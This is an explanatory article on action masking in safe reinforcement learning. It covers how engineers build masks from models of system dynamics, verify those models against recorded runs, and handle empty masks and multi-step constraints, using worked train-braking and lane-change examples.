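# Action masking in safe reinforcement learning: how masks are built from known dynamics and what knowledge they require

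## What an action mask is and when an action counts as safe

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. An action mask is a function that gives the set of actions the agent may choose from in each state. Engineers use masks to keep the agent from taking actions that would break a safety rule, both while it learns and after it goes into service. To decide which actions to remove, they have to predict what each action leads to.

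### Reinforcement learning in brief

The agent interacts with its environment, which is everything outside the agent that its actions affect. At each step, the agent observes the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, which is called a transition, and returns a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook, defines the agent's goal as getting the highest return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. The agent's policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on earlier ones, the process is called a Markov decision process.

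A reinforcement learning agent is not told which action was correct, so it has to find out by trying actions, and early in training it acts more or less at random. A designer can subtract reward for every safety violation, but the agent must commit violations to learn from them, and the penalties may not be enough to stop them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained in a small grid world where they could slip into lava. The agent without any safety mechanism reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

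### Masks from rules and masks for safety

*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) defines a mask as a function m(s, a) that equals 1 if the agent may take action a in state s, and 0 if it may not. A neural network that represents a policy has a fixed number of outputs, one per action, so the software sets a masked action's probability to zero instead of removing its output, then rescales the other probabilities. If three actions each have probability 1/3 and the mask blocks one, the other two get 1/2 each.

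Most masks serve purposes other than safety. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) studies strategy games, where the rules make many of the network's possible actions invalid, such as walking into a wall, and the mask is built from those rules. Stappert and colleagues use masks to pass on human know-how. In an inventory problem, for example, a mask might forbid producing more than twice the previous period's demand. If that rule of thumb is poor, the firm loses some money.

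A physical system has no rulebook of this kind. A train can execute a command to accelerate towards the end of the track just as it can execute a command to brake, and the list of commands doesn't show that accelerating there is unsafe. Someone has to work that out from how trains move.

### Dead ends

Suppose a train is travelling at 10 m/s towards a fixed point on the track, the end point, and the only rule is that it must never pass that point. Once a second, its controller chooses either to accelerate at 1 m/s² or to brake at 2 m/s², and that action lasts the full second. Braking slows the train until it stops, then keeps it stopped. The state consists of the train's speed v and its distance d to the end point. With a braking rate B of 2 m/s², the train needs v²/(2B) = 100/4 = 25 m to stop.

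If the train is instead 20 m from the end point, it has broken no rule. Braking for one second takes it 9 m and slows it to 8 m/s. Another second of braking takes it 7 m further and slows it to 6 m/s, with 4 m left. During the third second, still braking, it passes the end point at about 4.5 m/s. Accelerating at any stage would make it pass the end point faster.

The train was in a dead end, a state that breaks no rule yet but from which every sequence of actions ends in a violation. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. They distinguish the constraint set, all states that obey the rules now, from the safe set, the states from which the system continues to obey them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) and *Learning Barrier Certificates*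 (2021) call dead-end states irrecoverable. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, apply the term "dead-end" to intensive-care patients who will die whatever treatment follows.

An action that leads to a permitted state may therefore still be unsafe. Suppose the train is 30 m from the end point, moving at 10 m/s, and accelerates for one second. It is then 19.5 m away at 11 m/s, which is a permitted state, but it needs 30.25 m to stop. A test that checked only whether the next state is permitted would have allowed the action.

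How far ahead a test must look depends on how soon a dead end leads to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes that every dead end produces a violation within a fixed number of steps, so a planner with perfect foresight over that many steps can avoid dead ends as well as violations. The assumption is reasonable for the train, because braking to a stop takes v/B seconds, or five seconds from 10 m/s, and a train in a dead end passes the end point within that time. A faster train needs a longer look-ahead, so the number of steps is fixed only if the train has a top speed. In a toy problem that Fatemi and colleagues built, an agent in a dead end wanders for a random number of steps before it fails, so it is much less clear how long a look-ahead would be enough.

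A single number per state can also replace the look-ahead, using a method set out in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026). Let h(s) be a measure that is zero or below when state s obeys the rule. For each policy, take the largest value that h reaches at any future time, then take the smallest of these values over all policies. If the result is above zero, no policy can prevent a violation. For the train, let h be −d, where d is the distance to the end point. The best policy is to brake throughout, which gives v²/2B − d. At 20 m the result is +5, so the train overshoots by 5 m even under full braking. At 30 m it is −5, so the train can stop with 5 m to spare.

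### Invariant sets

Finding a region with no dead ends is usually easier than listing every dead end. An invariant set of safe states is such a region. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains the two kinds used in control theory. A set is forward invariant if a given controller always keeps the system inside it, and control invariant if every state in it has at least one permitted input that keeps the system inside. A mask needs a control invariant set, because the agent's policy is still changing.

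For the train, the states with d ≥ v²/2B form an invariant set because braking leaves the margin d − v²/2B unchanged. In one second of braking, the train covers v − B/2 metres, and its braking distance shrinks by the same amount. If the train stops partway through the second, it has travelled exactly its braking distance, so the margin is still the same. For example, one second of braking from 30 m at 10 m/s takes the train to 21 m at 8 m/s, where it needs 16 m to stop. The margin is 5 m before and after.

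This set is also the largest possible, because every permitted state outside it is a dead end. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest such set the viability kernel. For more complicated machines, engineers often have to use a smaller invariant set. In the train example, a much smaller one contains only the states in which the train is standing still before the end point. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that many robots can reach a set of this kind simply by decelerating. Braking then serves as the fallback, a controller known to keep the system safe when no other action has passed the safety check.

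### The safety function and the actions it passes

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines a safety function φ(s, a) that returns 1 if action a has been verified as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. Verification typically means computing a set that contains every state the action could lead to, then checking that each of those states obeys the rules and has a verified action of its own. The actions that pass make up the provably safe action set, A_φ(s), and a safety mask offers the agent exactly this set.

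For the train at 10 m/s, the safety function can test whether the next state satisfies d ≥ v²/2B:

| Distance to end point | After accelerating for 1 s | After braking for 1 s | Actions the mask allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 39.5 m left, needs 30.25 m | 41 m left, needs 16 m | accelerate, brake |
| 30 m | 19.5 m left, needs 30.25 m | 21 m left, needs 16 m | brake |
| 20 m | 9.5 m left, needs 30.25 m | 11 m left, needs 16 m | none |

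The test has to apply to the state after the action. At 30 m the train can still stop, so a test of the current state would allow acceleration, which would take the train into a dead end.

If A_φ(s) is the set of verified actions, A_s(s) the set of actions that are in fact safe, and A the set of all actions, then A_φ(s) ⊆ A_s(s) ⊆ A. Every verified action is safe because it has been checked against every outcome it could have. However, some safe actions may be rejected. The computed set of next states may include some that the system can never reach, and one bad state among them is enough to reject a harmless action. An engineer may also choose a cruder test to save computing time. For example, a train moving at 10 m/s can safely accelerate from 40.75 m outwards (10.5 m covered while accelerating, plus 30.25 m to stop). A function that allowed acceleration only from 60 m outwards would never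 allow an unsafe action, but it would make the train brake earlier than necessary and arrive late.

The definition of a safe action becomes stricter when outcomes are random. Fatemi and colleagues work with probabilities: if a treatment leads to death or a dead end with a probability of at least 80%, the policy should select it no more than 20% of the time. The safety function of Krasowski and colleagues does not grade actions by probability, and returns 0 (unsafe) if even one possible outcome cannot be verified as safe. In traffic, this would often rule out every action, because another driver can always cause a collision. Krasowski and colleagues note that practitioners therefore often weaken the specification to legal or passive safety, which does not count an unavoidable violation against the agent if somebody else caused it.

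### Why a verified action is always available

The guarantee follows by induction. An action is verified if it passes the safety function φ, and a state is verified if it obeys the rules and has at least one verified action. By the definition of φ, a verified action can lead only to verified states. If the system starts in a verified state and the agent takes only verified actions, every later state is therefore safe and the agent always has a verified action available.

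The safety argument holds whichever verified action the agent picks. An untrained network that chooses at random is therefore as safe as a fully trained one, which makes masks attractive during training. But safety also depends on the starting state. If the train starts in a dead end, as in the last row of the table, the mask is empty and no other mask could keep the train safe.

The definition of φ is circular, because φ at one state refers to verified actions at the next. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to end this recursion. In their experiments, they computed an invariant set beforehand, then checked at each step only whether all possible next states lay inside it. The other way is to predict a whole sequence of actions and confirm that it ends in a set already known to be safe, such as the states where the train is standing still. If training episodes have a fixed length,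 the recursion can also stop at the end of the episode, since the last state must obey the rules but needs no verified action. This suits simulations better than railways, because an episode could end with the train 20 m out at 10 m/s and still count as safe.

The induction also assumes a conformant model, one whose predicted behaviours include everything the real system can do that bears on safety.

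### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort provably safe methods by how they change the agent's actions. Action replacement checks the action the agent chooses and, if it fails, substitutes a verified one, which can be drawn at random from the provably safe set or come from a fallback controller. Action projection also acts after the agent chooses, but it substitutes the verified action closest to the choice. Action masking restricts the choice beforehand, so the agent never outputs an unverified action. Suppose the train could pick any rate between full braking and full acceleration, and at 30 m the agent chose to accelerate. Replacement with the fallback would apply the full 2 m/s² of braking. Projection would apply about 0.95 m/s², the gentlest braking that keeps the train out of a dead end. A mask would have limited the agent to rates that brake at least that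 hard.

A shield is a component that blocks or changes unsafe actions. A pre-shield, such as an action mask, gives the policy a set of allowed choices, while a post-shield transforms the policy's choice afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows how to convert either kind into the other. The pre-shield derived from a post-shield allows exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. The same knowledge of the dynamics can serve both designs.

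Masking requires more checking than replacement, though. Replacement needs to check only the proposed action and have a fallback ready, while a mask must check enough actions in every state the agent visits, before the agent chooses. Krasowski and colleagues warn that if only one or a few actions can be verified quickly, the agent has too little to explore and cannot learn properly. With a short list of actions, the software can run φ on each, which for the train means two checks a second. With a continuous range, it has to describe a whole region of verified actions at once. In their review of 47 provably safe methods, Krasowski and colleagues found no earlier mask for continuous actions, so they proposed a simple one to include masking in their benchmark. Replacement performed best on average in that benchmark.

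## Writing the safety model and testing it against the real system

A safety function relies on predictions from a safety model, which describes how the system moves, what can disturb it and which states are forbidden. Krasowski and colleagues note that if no such model is available, provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable and only methods with weaker guarantees remain.

### What the model has to contain

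The table lists the items, with illustrative entries for the train and for a car moving into the next lane of a motorway.

| Item | Where it usually comes from | Train | Car changing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables that bear on safety | physics, expert judgement | speed, distance to the end point | own position, speed and heading; position and speed of each nearby vehicle |
| Forbidden states | operating rules, traffic law | any position past the end point | overlap with another vehicle or the road edge |
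| Equations of motion, or a table of transitions | physics, data sheets | accelerates at 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² | how steering and pedals change heading and speed |
| Disturbance bound | recorded runs, expert judgement | braking may be up to 0.4 m/s² weaker | loss of grip on a wet road, side wind |
| Length of the control cycle | designer's choice, computer's data sheet | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| Limits on other agents | traffic law, recorded traffic | none needed on a closed line | nobody reverses; drivers behind react within 1 s |
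| Measurement error | sensor data sheets, calibration runs | 1 m in distance, 0.2 m/s in speed | range error, vehicles hidden from view |
| Fallback or safe terminal set | expert judgement, then a calculation | brake; standing still before the end point | stay in lane and brake; standing still in a permitted place |

A variable belongs in the safety model's state if two situations that differ only in that variable could need different masks. The train's timetable can be left out because it doesn't affect the mask. A car's state should include the positions of neighbouring vehicles, although a controller that only steered the car along an empty lane would not need them. Krasowski and colleagues note that the state used for safety is often larger than the one used for ordinary control.

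The length of the control cycle matters because the agent cannot correct an action until the cycle ends. With brakes of 2 m/s², a train at 10 m/s can safely accelerate for one second if it has at least 40.75 m of clear track ahead. If its controller chose an action every half second, the train would cover 5.125 m while accelerating and then need 27.56 m to stop, so about 32.7 m of clear track would be enough.

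Measurement error increases the braking distance a mask has to reserve. If the speed reading is 10 m/s, the train may be moving at 10.2 m/s and need 26.01 m to stop, and it may be 1 m closer to the end point than the distance reading shows. The mask therefore has to reserve 27.01 m, compared with 25 m if the sensors were perfect.

The entries also differ in how easily an engineer can find them. Krasowski (2024) notes in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that a model of the vehicle itself often already exists, or engineers can estimate one from recorded trajectories. Other road users are harder to model because nobody knows what they will do next.

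### Why the model can be simpler than the machine

How hard a real train brakes depends on the temperature of its brakes, the weight of its passengers and the state of the rails. A safety model can leave out these details and assume only that the brakes deliver at least 1.6 m/s². If that assumption is true, the model is conformant, meaning that its predicted stops include every stop the real train can make. An action that is safe for all the predicted stops is then safe for the real train. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover random variation, the engineers' ignorance of the system and every aspect of the dynamics that affects safety. The model can otherwise be crude, which makes it much quicker to check.

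*Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) simplifies the model of a six-joint robot arm in which each joint's movement affects the others. An inner controller cancels most of these effects, so the paper models each joint separately, as if the outer controller could command its acceleration directly. The model represents the remaining effects as a bounded disturbance on the motion and a bounded error on the measured position.

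### Comparing the model with recorded runs

An engineer still has to check whether the model conforms to the real system. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2019) surveys the formal relations that can hold between the two. Reachset conformance suits most masks. A reachable set contains all states the system could be in at a given time under any permitted disturbance. Liu and colleagues call a model reachset conformant if, at every moment of every test run, the measured output lies inside the reachable set computed for that run's starting state and inputs.

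For the train, the procedure goes like this:

1. Fix the nominal equations. Braking from 10 m/s for one second should slow the train to 8 m/s and take it 9 m.
2. Decide where the disturbance enters. Here it changes the braking rate by at most w, so the predicted speed after one second is anything from 8 − w to 8 + w, and the predicted distance is anything from 9 − w/2 to 9 + w/2.
3. Record some runs and compare. Suppose three test stops give speeds of 8.1, 8.2 and 8.4 m/s after one second. With w = 0.2, the model covers the first two stops but not the third.
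4. Enlarge w until the model covers every run, and no further. The result is w = 0.4.

The model now allows braking rates between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s². Only the lower figure matters for stopping, and it gives a braking distance of 100/3.2 = 31.25 m.

The last step is to find the smallest w that is at least 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which is a very small optimisation problem. Real machines have several disturbances, and widening any of them may explain the same measurement. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the widths that make the reachable sets as small as possible overall while still containing every measurement. If the system is linear and its equations are known, this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The problem is harder if the equations also have to come from the data. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) extends the approach to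 nonlinear systems and to three levels of prior knowledge: the equations are known, only their form is known, or nothing is known and the whole model comes from data.

An ordinary fitted model is not enough, because fitting minimises the average error. In the three test stops, the train braked at 1.9, 1.8 and 1.6 m/s², an average of about 1.77. A mask built on that average would reserve 28.3 m for braking, and the train would overshoot by about 3 m in the third stop. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) make the general point that a model can describe a system well on average without bounding how far the system departs from it.

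Trace conformance and simulation conformance are stricter than reachset conformance. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each recorded sequence of outputs as a whole, and simulation conformance requires it to reproduce the sequence of internal states as well. Reachset conformance checks each moment separately, so a model can pass even if no single predicted run matches the whole recording. That is enough for a rule such as "never pass the end point", which a single position can break. Rules about the order of events may need trace conformance. For both kinds of rule, the comparison has to include every variable that the rule or the mask uses, which for the train means speed as well as distance.

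### What recorded runs cannot show

A single measurement outside the predicted set proves that a model is not conformant, but no number of measurements inside the set can prove that it is. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) distinguishes the straightforward task of checking existing recordings against a model from the harder task of choosing enough test runs to support a safety argument. It recommends choosing runs that are likely to expose a fault in the model. For the train, that means testing with wet rails, hot brakes and a full load, because three stops on a dry afternoon would be weak evidence even if they fitted the model well.

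Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) show in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that, under certain conditions, the expected probability of covering a new run is at least 1 − p/(n + 1), where p is the number of parameters set from the data and n is the number of runs. The train model has one such parameter, so three runs guarantee only 75%, and 99% takes 99 runs. The new run must also be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning roughly that it comes from the same mix of conditions, so data from dry stops gives no guarantee for wet ones.

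Lützow and colleagues tested the method on a car brake mounted on a test bench. They recorded eight stops from 100 km/h at different temperatures, with dry, wet and corroded discs. They fitted a single conventional model to six of the stops, and its mean-square error in predicting brake pressure was at least seven times that of models fitted to one stop each. They then added uncertainty to this model and increased it until the predicted sets contained all six recordings. The sets also contained the two stops that had not been used for fitting.

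That result is encouraging, but it rests on a few similar tests. Both held-back stops were dry, and all eight used the same disc, the same pads and the same commanded pressure. The uncertainty set had six adjustable widths, so with six runs the formula guarantees at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Reaching 99% would take 599 runs. Lützow and colleagues say that a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests, with varied inputs.

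A conformant model can also go out of date. When the researchers doubled a gain in the software that controls brake pressure, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the stop. They recorded one new run and widened the set to include it. If there are no recordings after such a change, they suggest adding a margin based on engineering judgement, which has no statistical guarantee.

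A learning agent may also find behaviour that the test runs missed. Liu and colleagues frequently found that if their robot model was too simple, the software designed a controller that would have made the real robot unstable. One reason was that the test runs had not excited the relevant dynamics. They recommend fitting the model, designing the controller, running the robot with it, and adding the new recordings if any fall outside the predicted sets. These steps are repeated until all the recordings from a new run fall inside the predicted sets. A reinforcement learning policy changes throughout training, so test runs that were adequate for an early policy may not be adequate for a later one.

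### Bounds that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose nobody ran the test stops, and the model still has a braking rate of 2 m/s² while the real brakes deliver 1.6 m/s². At 10 m/s, the mask lets the train get as close as 25 m to the end point before braking. The train needs 31.25 m to stop, so it overshoots by 6.25 m, passing the end point at about 4.5 m/s. The overshoot grows with the square of the speed. At 20 m/s, the mask would reserve 100 m but the train would need 125 m, an overshoot of 25 m.

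The obvious remedy, assuming very weak brakes, also has a drawback. The table shows three choices of assumed braking strength for a train at 10 m/s whose brakes actually deliver 1.6 m/s².

| Braking rate in the model | Distance the mask reserves | Mask allows accelerating from | Outcome of braking at the reserved distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 25 m | 40.75 m | overshoots by 6.25 m |
| 1.6 m/s² | 31.25 m | 48.3 m | stops at the end point |
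| 1 m/s² | 50 m | 71 m | stops 18.75 m short |

With the most cautious model, the mask forbids accelerating between 48.3 m and 71 m, although accelerating there would be safe. The agent never tries it, so it cannot learn that a faster approach would have earned more reward. If the engineer widened the bound until it included a braking rate of zero, no moving train would have a verified action, and a stationary train would have to stay where it was.

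Rausch and Oehlerking describe the same trade-off, in which a model that permits every kind of behaviour conforms to almost any recording but is of little use. Tight bounds usually require more data or a better physical model. Lützow and colleagues built one brake model from physical equations and another from a neural network that treated the hydraulic unit as a black box. Both covered all the recordings, but the black-box model predicted wider sets. Engineers can also model components separately and then connect the models. The combined model is still conformant, but it is typically looser than one fitted to the whole system at once.

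### Empty masks

When the mask permits no action, the software has no probabilities to rescale, so the designer has to decide beforehand what command the machine will receive. This is usually the fallback.

A mask can rule out every action because the system started in a dead end or because the model is wrong. The train with weak brakes, for example, is 25 m out at 10 m/s. It brakes for one second, as the mask requires, and is then 15.8 m out at 8.4 m/s. According to the model, it now needs 17.64 m to stop, so neither action passes. A model monitor, which compares each observed transition with the model, would detect the weak brakes at the same moment, when the train has already been in a dead end for a full second.

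Conflicting rules can leave a mask with no allowed actions even if the model is perfect. Suppose the railway adds a punctuality rule that trains must not drop below 8 m/s until they are within 10 m of the end point. A train 16 m out at 8 m/s must brake now to stop in time, but braking would break the new rule, so the mask excludes every action even though each rule is reasonable on its own.

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) checks for such conflicts before the agent runs. It calls a set of rules realizable if, for every observation o and every record h of past steps, some action a satisfies all the rules. In symbols, this is ∀o, h ∃a: φ(a, o, h), where φ is the whole set of rules. The checking program treats the observation and the record as an opponent's moves and looks for a pair that leaves the agent with no action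 that satisfies all the rules. If it finds one, the designer has to change the rules.

The check can run forever if the rules refer back to earlier values without limit. Kim and colleagues therefore use only rules for which the current state and action determine the safety-relevant part of the next state, and they prove that the check always finishes for such rules. This requires known, deterministic dynamics, so an engineer would have to account for a disturbance in the rules themselves, for instance by assuming the train brakes at 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s².

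They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target among unknown obstacles, using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Some rules prevented collisions, such as one that forbade turning right if any lidar reading was below a threshold calculated from the robot's largest possible turn. Another rule stopped the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same place. They divided the range of actions into cells and counted any action in the same cell as a repeat. With large cells and a long memory of past actions, the rule could therefore forbid every action. The next table shows in how many of 500 test episodes the robot ran out of permitted actions.

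| Steps remembered | Coarse grid (3) | Medium grid (5) | Fine grid (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The bottom right entry shows a flaw that testing alone would have missed. Five hundred episodes with a fine grid and a memory of 100 steps had turned up no problem, but the realizability check proved that the robot could still face a situation with no permitted action.

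Kim and colleagues ran five agents of varying quality with a configuration that had passed the check. One agent had no access to the lidar readings and collided in 78% of its runs. Collision rules alone brought every agent's collision rate to zero, but the blind agent still reached its target in only 40% of runs because it tended to move back and forth until time ran out. Adding the rule against repetition and choosing the safe action closest to the agent's own raised this to 69%. These changes also allowed collisions in about 1% of runs, which Kim and colleagues attribute to obstacles that the lidar did not fully detect. More lidar beams would have prevented these collisions. The rules were realizable throughout, so the fault lay in the measurement entry of the safety model. Their shield corrects actions after the agent has chosen them, but a mask built from the same rules would have the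 same fault.

### When other agents can force a collision

If the safety model allows other drivers to do anything physically possible, even a car waiting at a red light has an empty mask, because another driver could hit it. Slightly milder assumptions may leave only trivial actions, as in Krasowski's example of a car that can only stand still at an urban intersection.

Legal safety removes this problem by requiring the car to avoid only collisions that could happen while other road users obey the traffic rules. Suppose a car at 25 m/s wants to move in front of one travelling at 30 m/s. If the driver behind might accelerate indefinitely, no gap is large enough. If the model assumes this driver reacts within one second and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more, the gap shrinks by 5 m during the reaction and 2.5 m during braking. The mask can then allow the lane change with any gap above 7.5 m, provided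 the car in front keeps its speed and the other checks pass.

Passive safety requires the robot to be at rest before any collision occurs, though someone may still walk into it once it has stopped. It does not assume that others follow rules, only that there is a known limit on how fast they can approach. A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs one second and half a metre to stop. If people in the building move at up to 2 m/s, it has to start braking while the nearest person is still at least 2.5 m away.

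Both definitions change what the guarantee means. Recordings can refute the 1.6 m/s² braking rate, because it describes what the brakes do. A reaction time taken from traffic law describes how quickly drivers ought to react, and recordings of real traffic will certainly include slower drivers. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap in the lane-change example would have to be 10 m. A designer can keep the one-second limit anyway, because its purpose is to determine which collisions count as the car's fault, but the passengers are exposed to all collisions, including those that are not.

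## Masks from one-step cost constraints

The simplest masks put a number on each action and remove the actions whose number is too high. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, give the general form. For each rule, the designer writes a cost c(s, a) that depends only on the current state and the next action, and chooses a threshold β. An action obeys the rule if c(s, a) ≤ β. The mask keeps the actions that obey every rule:

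S(s) = {a : c₁(s, a) ≤ β₁ and c₂(s, a) ≤ β₂ and … and c_N(s, a) ≤ β_N}

Suppose a train is 50 m from the end point, moving at 10 m/s on a line with a speed limit of 10.5 m/s. One cost is the train's speed after the action, with a threshold of 10.5 m/s. The other is how far the train is past the end point after the action, with a threshold of 0. Accelerating for a second would leave the train well short of the end point but moving at 11 m/s, which is over the speed limit. The mask therefore removes accelerating and leaves only braking, which satisfies both constraints. A cost can also be 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of 0.

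### Computing the cost before the action

A speedometer shows the train's new speed only after it has accelerated, but a mask needs that speed before the train accelerates. The designer can predict the next state with the safety model, or use a rule that an expert has already derived from the dynamics.

Some rules require almost no knowledge of the dynamics. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, mask the steering commands of a simulated car. In one version the steering has 21 settings and can move at most two settings per step, so the cost is the number of settings moved and β is 2. With two throttle settings there are 42 actions, and the mask leaves at most 10. This rule prevents jerky steering, but it doesn't depend on what is in front of the car.

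A rule for changing lanes safely requires far more knowledge. In *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to stay close to a desired speed by changing lanes on simulated motorways. The agent observed 13 numbers describing the traffic, and a formal safety check removed unsafe actions from its choices. The agent caused no collisions and outperformed a complex rule-based driver.

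The safety check comes from Pek, Zahn and Althoff, in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*. They start from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops. For two cars that brake equally hard, this distance is

d_safe = v_r·δ + v_r²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, δ is the rear driver's reaction time and b is the braking rate. Another formula covers a rear car that brakes harder, because the two cars could then touch while both are still moving.

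Suppose a car at 25 m/s moves in front of one travelling at 30 m/s, both can brake at 5 m/s², and the driver behind reacts within one second. The safe distance is 30 + 90 − 62.5 = 57.5 m, which allows for an emergency stop by the front car. In the earlier example of legal safety, 7.5 m was enough for the same two cars because the calculation assumed that the front car keeps its speed.

The gap has to be even larger when the manoeuvre begins. If the lane change takes four seconds, the faster car closes in by 20 m, so the starting gap must be 77.5 m. Pek and colleagues also assume that the driver behind may accelerate until the lane change is complete. Their engine model, with an assumed maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², gives about 0.8 m/s² at 30 m/s. The starting gap then has to be about 107 m, which is rare in dense traffic.

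The agent's car must also keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead in each of the two lanes for as long as it occupies that lane. If every inequality holds throughout the manoeuvre, the cost of changing lanes is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Each step takes only a little arithmetic because people have supplied the knowledge in advance. The check requires the position and speed of every relevant vehicle, how hard each can accelerate and brake, and how quickly drivers react. The proof also depends on the car starting in a safe state and the neighbouring vehicles staying in their lanes. If another vehicle merges into the gap, the proof no longer applies, and Pek and colleagues look for a way to brake that restores the safe distance within a set time.

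### Masking after training and masking inside the update

An agent can use a mask throughout training or only after deployment, and the choice affects what it learns. Q-learning, the algorithm that Kalweit and colleagues modify, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After a transition to state s′ with reward r, it moves this estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less and the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′.

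One approach is to train without the mask and apply it only at deployment, choosing the permitted action with the highest estimated value. Kalweit and colleagues show with a small example that this can miss the best safe policy. The agent comes to a fork where the lower path leads to a reward of +2 and the upper path leads to a second fork. At the second fork, one branch passes through an unsafe state and ends in +3, while the other is safe and ends in +1. There are no other rewards, and discounting can be ignored.

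| Method | Estimate for the upper path | Estimate for the lower path | What the agent does | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 3 | 2 | goes up and through the unsafe state | +3 |
| Mask only after training | 3 | 2 | goes up, then has to take the safe branch | +1 |
| Mask inside the update | 1 | 2 | goes down | +2 |

The mask allows the upper path at the first fork because that step leads to a safe state. An agent trained without the mask has learned to value this path at 3, but that value depends on a later branch that the mask blocks. The mask first restricts the agent at the second fork, when it can no longer get the +2.

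Constrained Q-learning avoids this by taking the maximum over permitted actions only:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ max over a′ in S(s′) of Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. At the second fork, the update uses only the +1 branch, so the upper path's estimate becomes 1 and the agent goes down. Constrained DQN, the neural network version, makes the same change to the values its network learns to predict. It needs no further knowledge of the dynamics, but the software must compute the mask for the next state of every training transition. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, need a different change.

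Kalweit and colleagues then extended the example to trees with between one and ten tempting but unsafe branches. They compared the masked update with ordinary Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity on reaching an unsafe state. The masked version found the best policy with 25% fewer samples when there was one branch and up to 90% fewer when there were ten. The trees favour masking because the penalised agent has to explore every added branch, while the masked agent can ignore it. The comparison also leaves out the work the mask's designer did to identify the unsafe states.

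### Constraints over several steps

Some rules concern a period of time, such as "change lanes at most twice in ten seconds". For these, Kalweit and colleagues estimate the total cost over the next H steps, assuming that the agent follows its current policy. Let j be the cost of a single step, here 1 for a lane change and 0 otherwise. The estimate J_h covers h steps and builds on the one for h − 1:

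- J₁(s, a) moves towards j.
- J_h(s, a) moves towards j + J_{h−1}(s′, a*), where a* is the permitted action with the highest Q-value in s′.

The mask then keeps the actions for which J_H(s, a) ≤ β. The sum has a fixed number of terms, so it needs no discounting, and the threshold β can be read directly as two lane changes. With discounting, the designer would have to find a discount factor and a penalty that together gave the same rule.

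However, J_H is an average. If an action leads to no lane changes half the time and four the other half, its average is two, so it passes even though it breaks the limit half the time. That may be acceptable for comfort, but a safety rule needs a bound on the worst outcome. The estimate also comes from experience, so it can be wrong early in training.

Kalweit and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for a related method, Constrained Policy Iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and improving it. The improvement step uses only actions for which the expected number of violations over the next H steps is zero. If every state has at least one such action and the true transition probabilities are known, the method converges to the best deterministic policy that obeys the constraints. A learning agent doesn't have these probabilities. The theorem does not cover sample-based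 Q-learning or neural networks, for which Kalweit and colleagues rely on experiments.

### The driving experiments

Kalweit and colleagues tested Constrained DQN on lane changes in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The agent could stay in its lane, move left or move right, while a separate controller handled acceleration and the distance to the car in front. The reward was highest when the car drove at its desired speed. All the agents learned from the same 500,000 transitions, which a random policy had collected beforehand.

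The mask combined three kinds of rule. A safety rule forbade leaving the road and any lane change that was unsafe given the predicted surrounding traffic. A keep-right rule made the car move right if it had at least ten seconds of clear road ahead in both its own lane and the lane to its right. The comfort rule was the limit of two lane changes in ten seconds, with H equal to five two-second steps. Staying in lane always counted as safe, and safety took priority if the rules conflicted.

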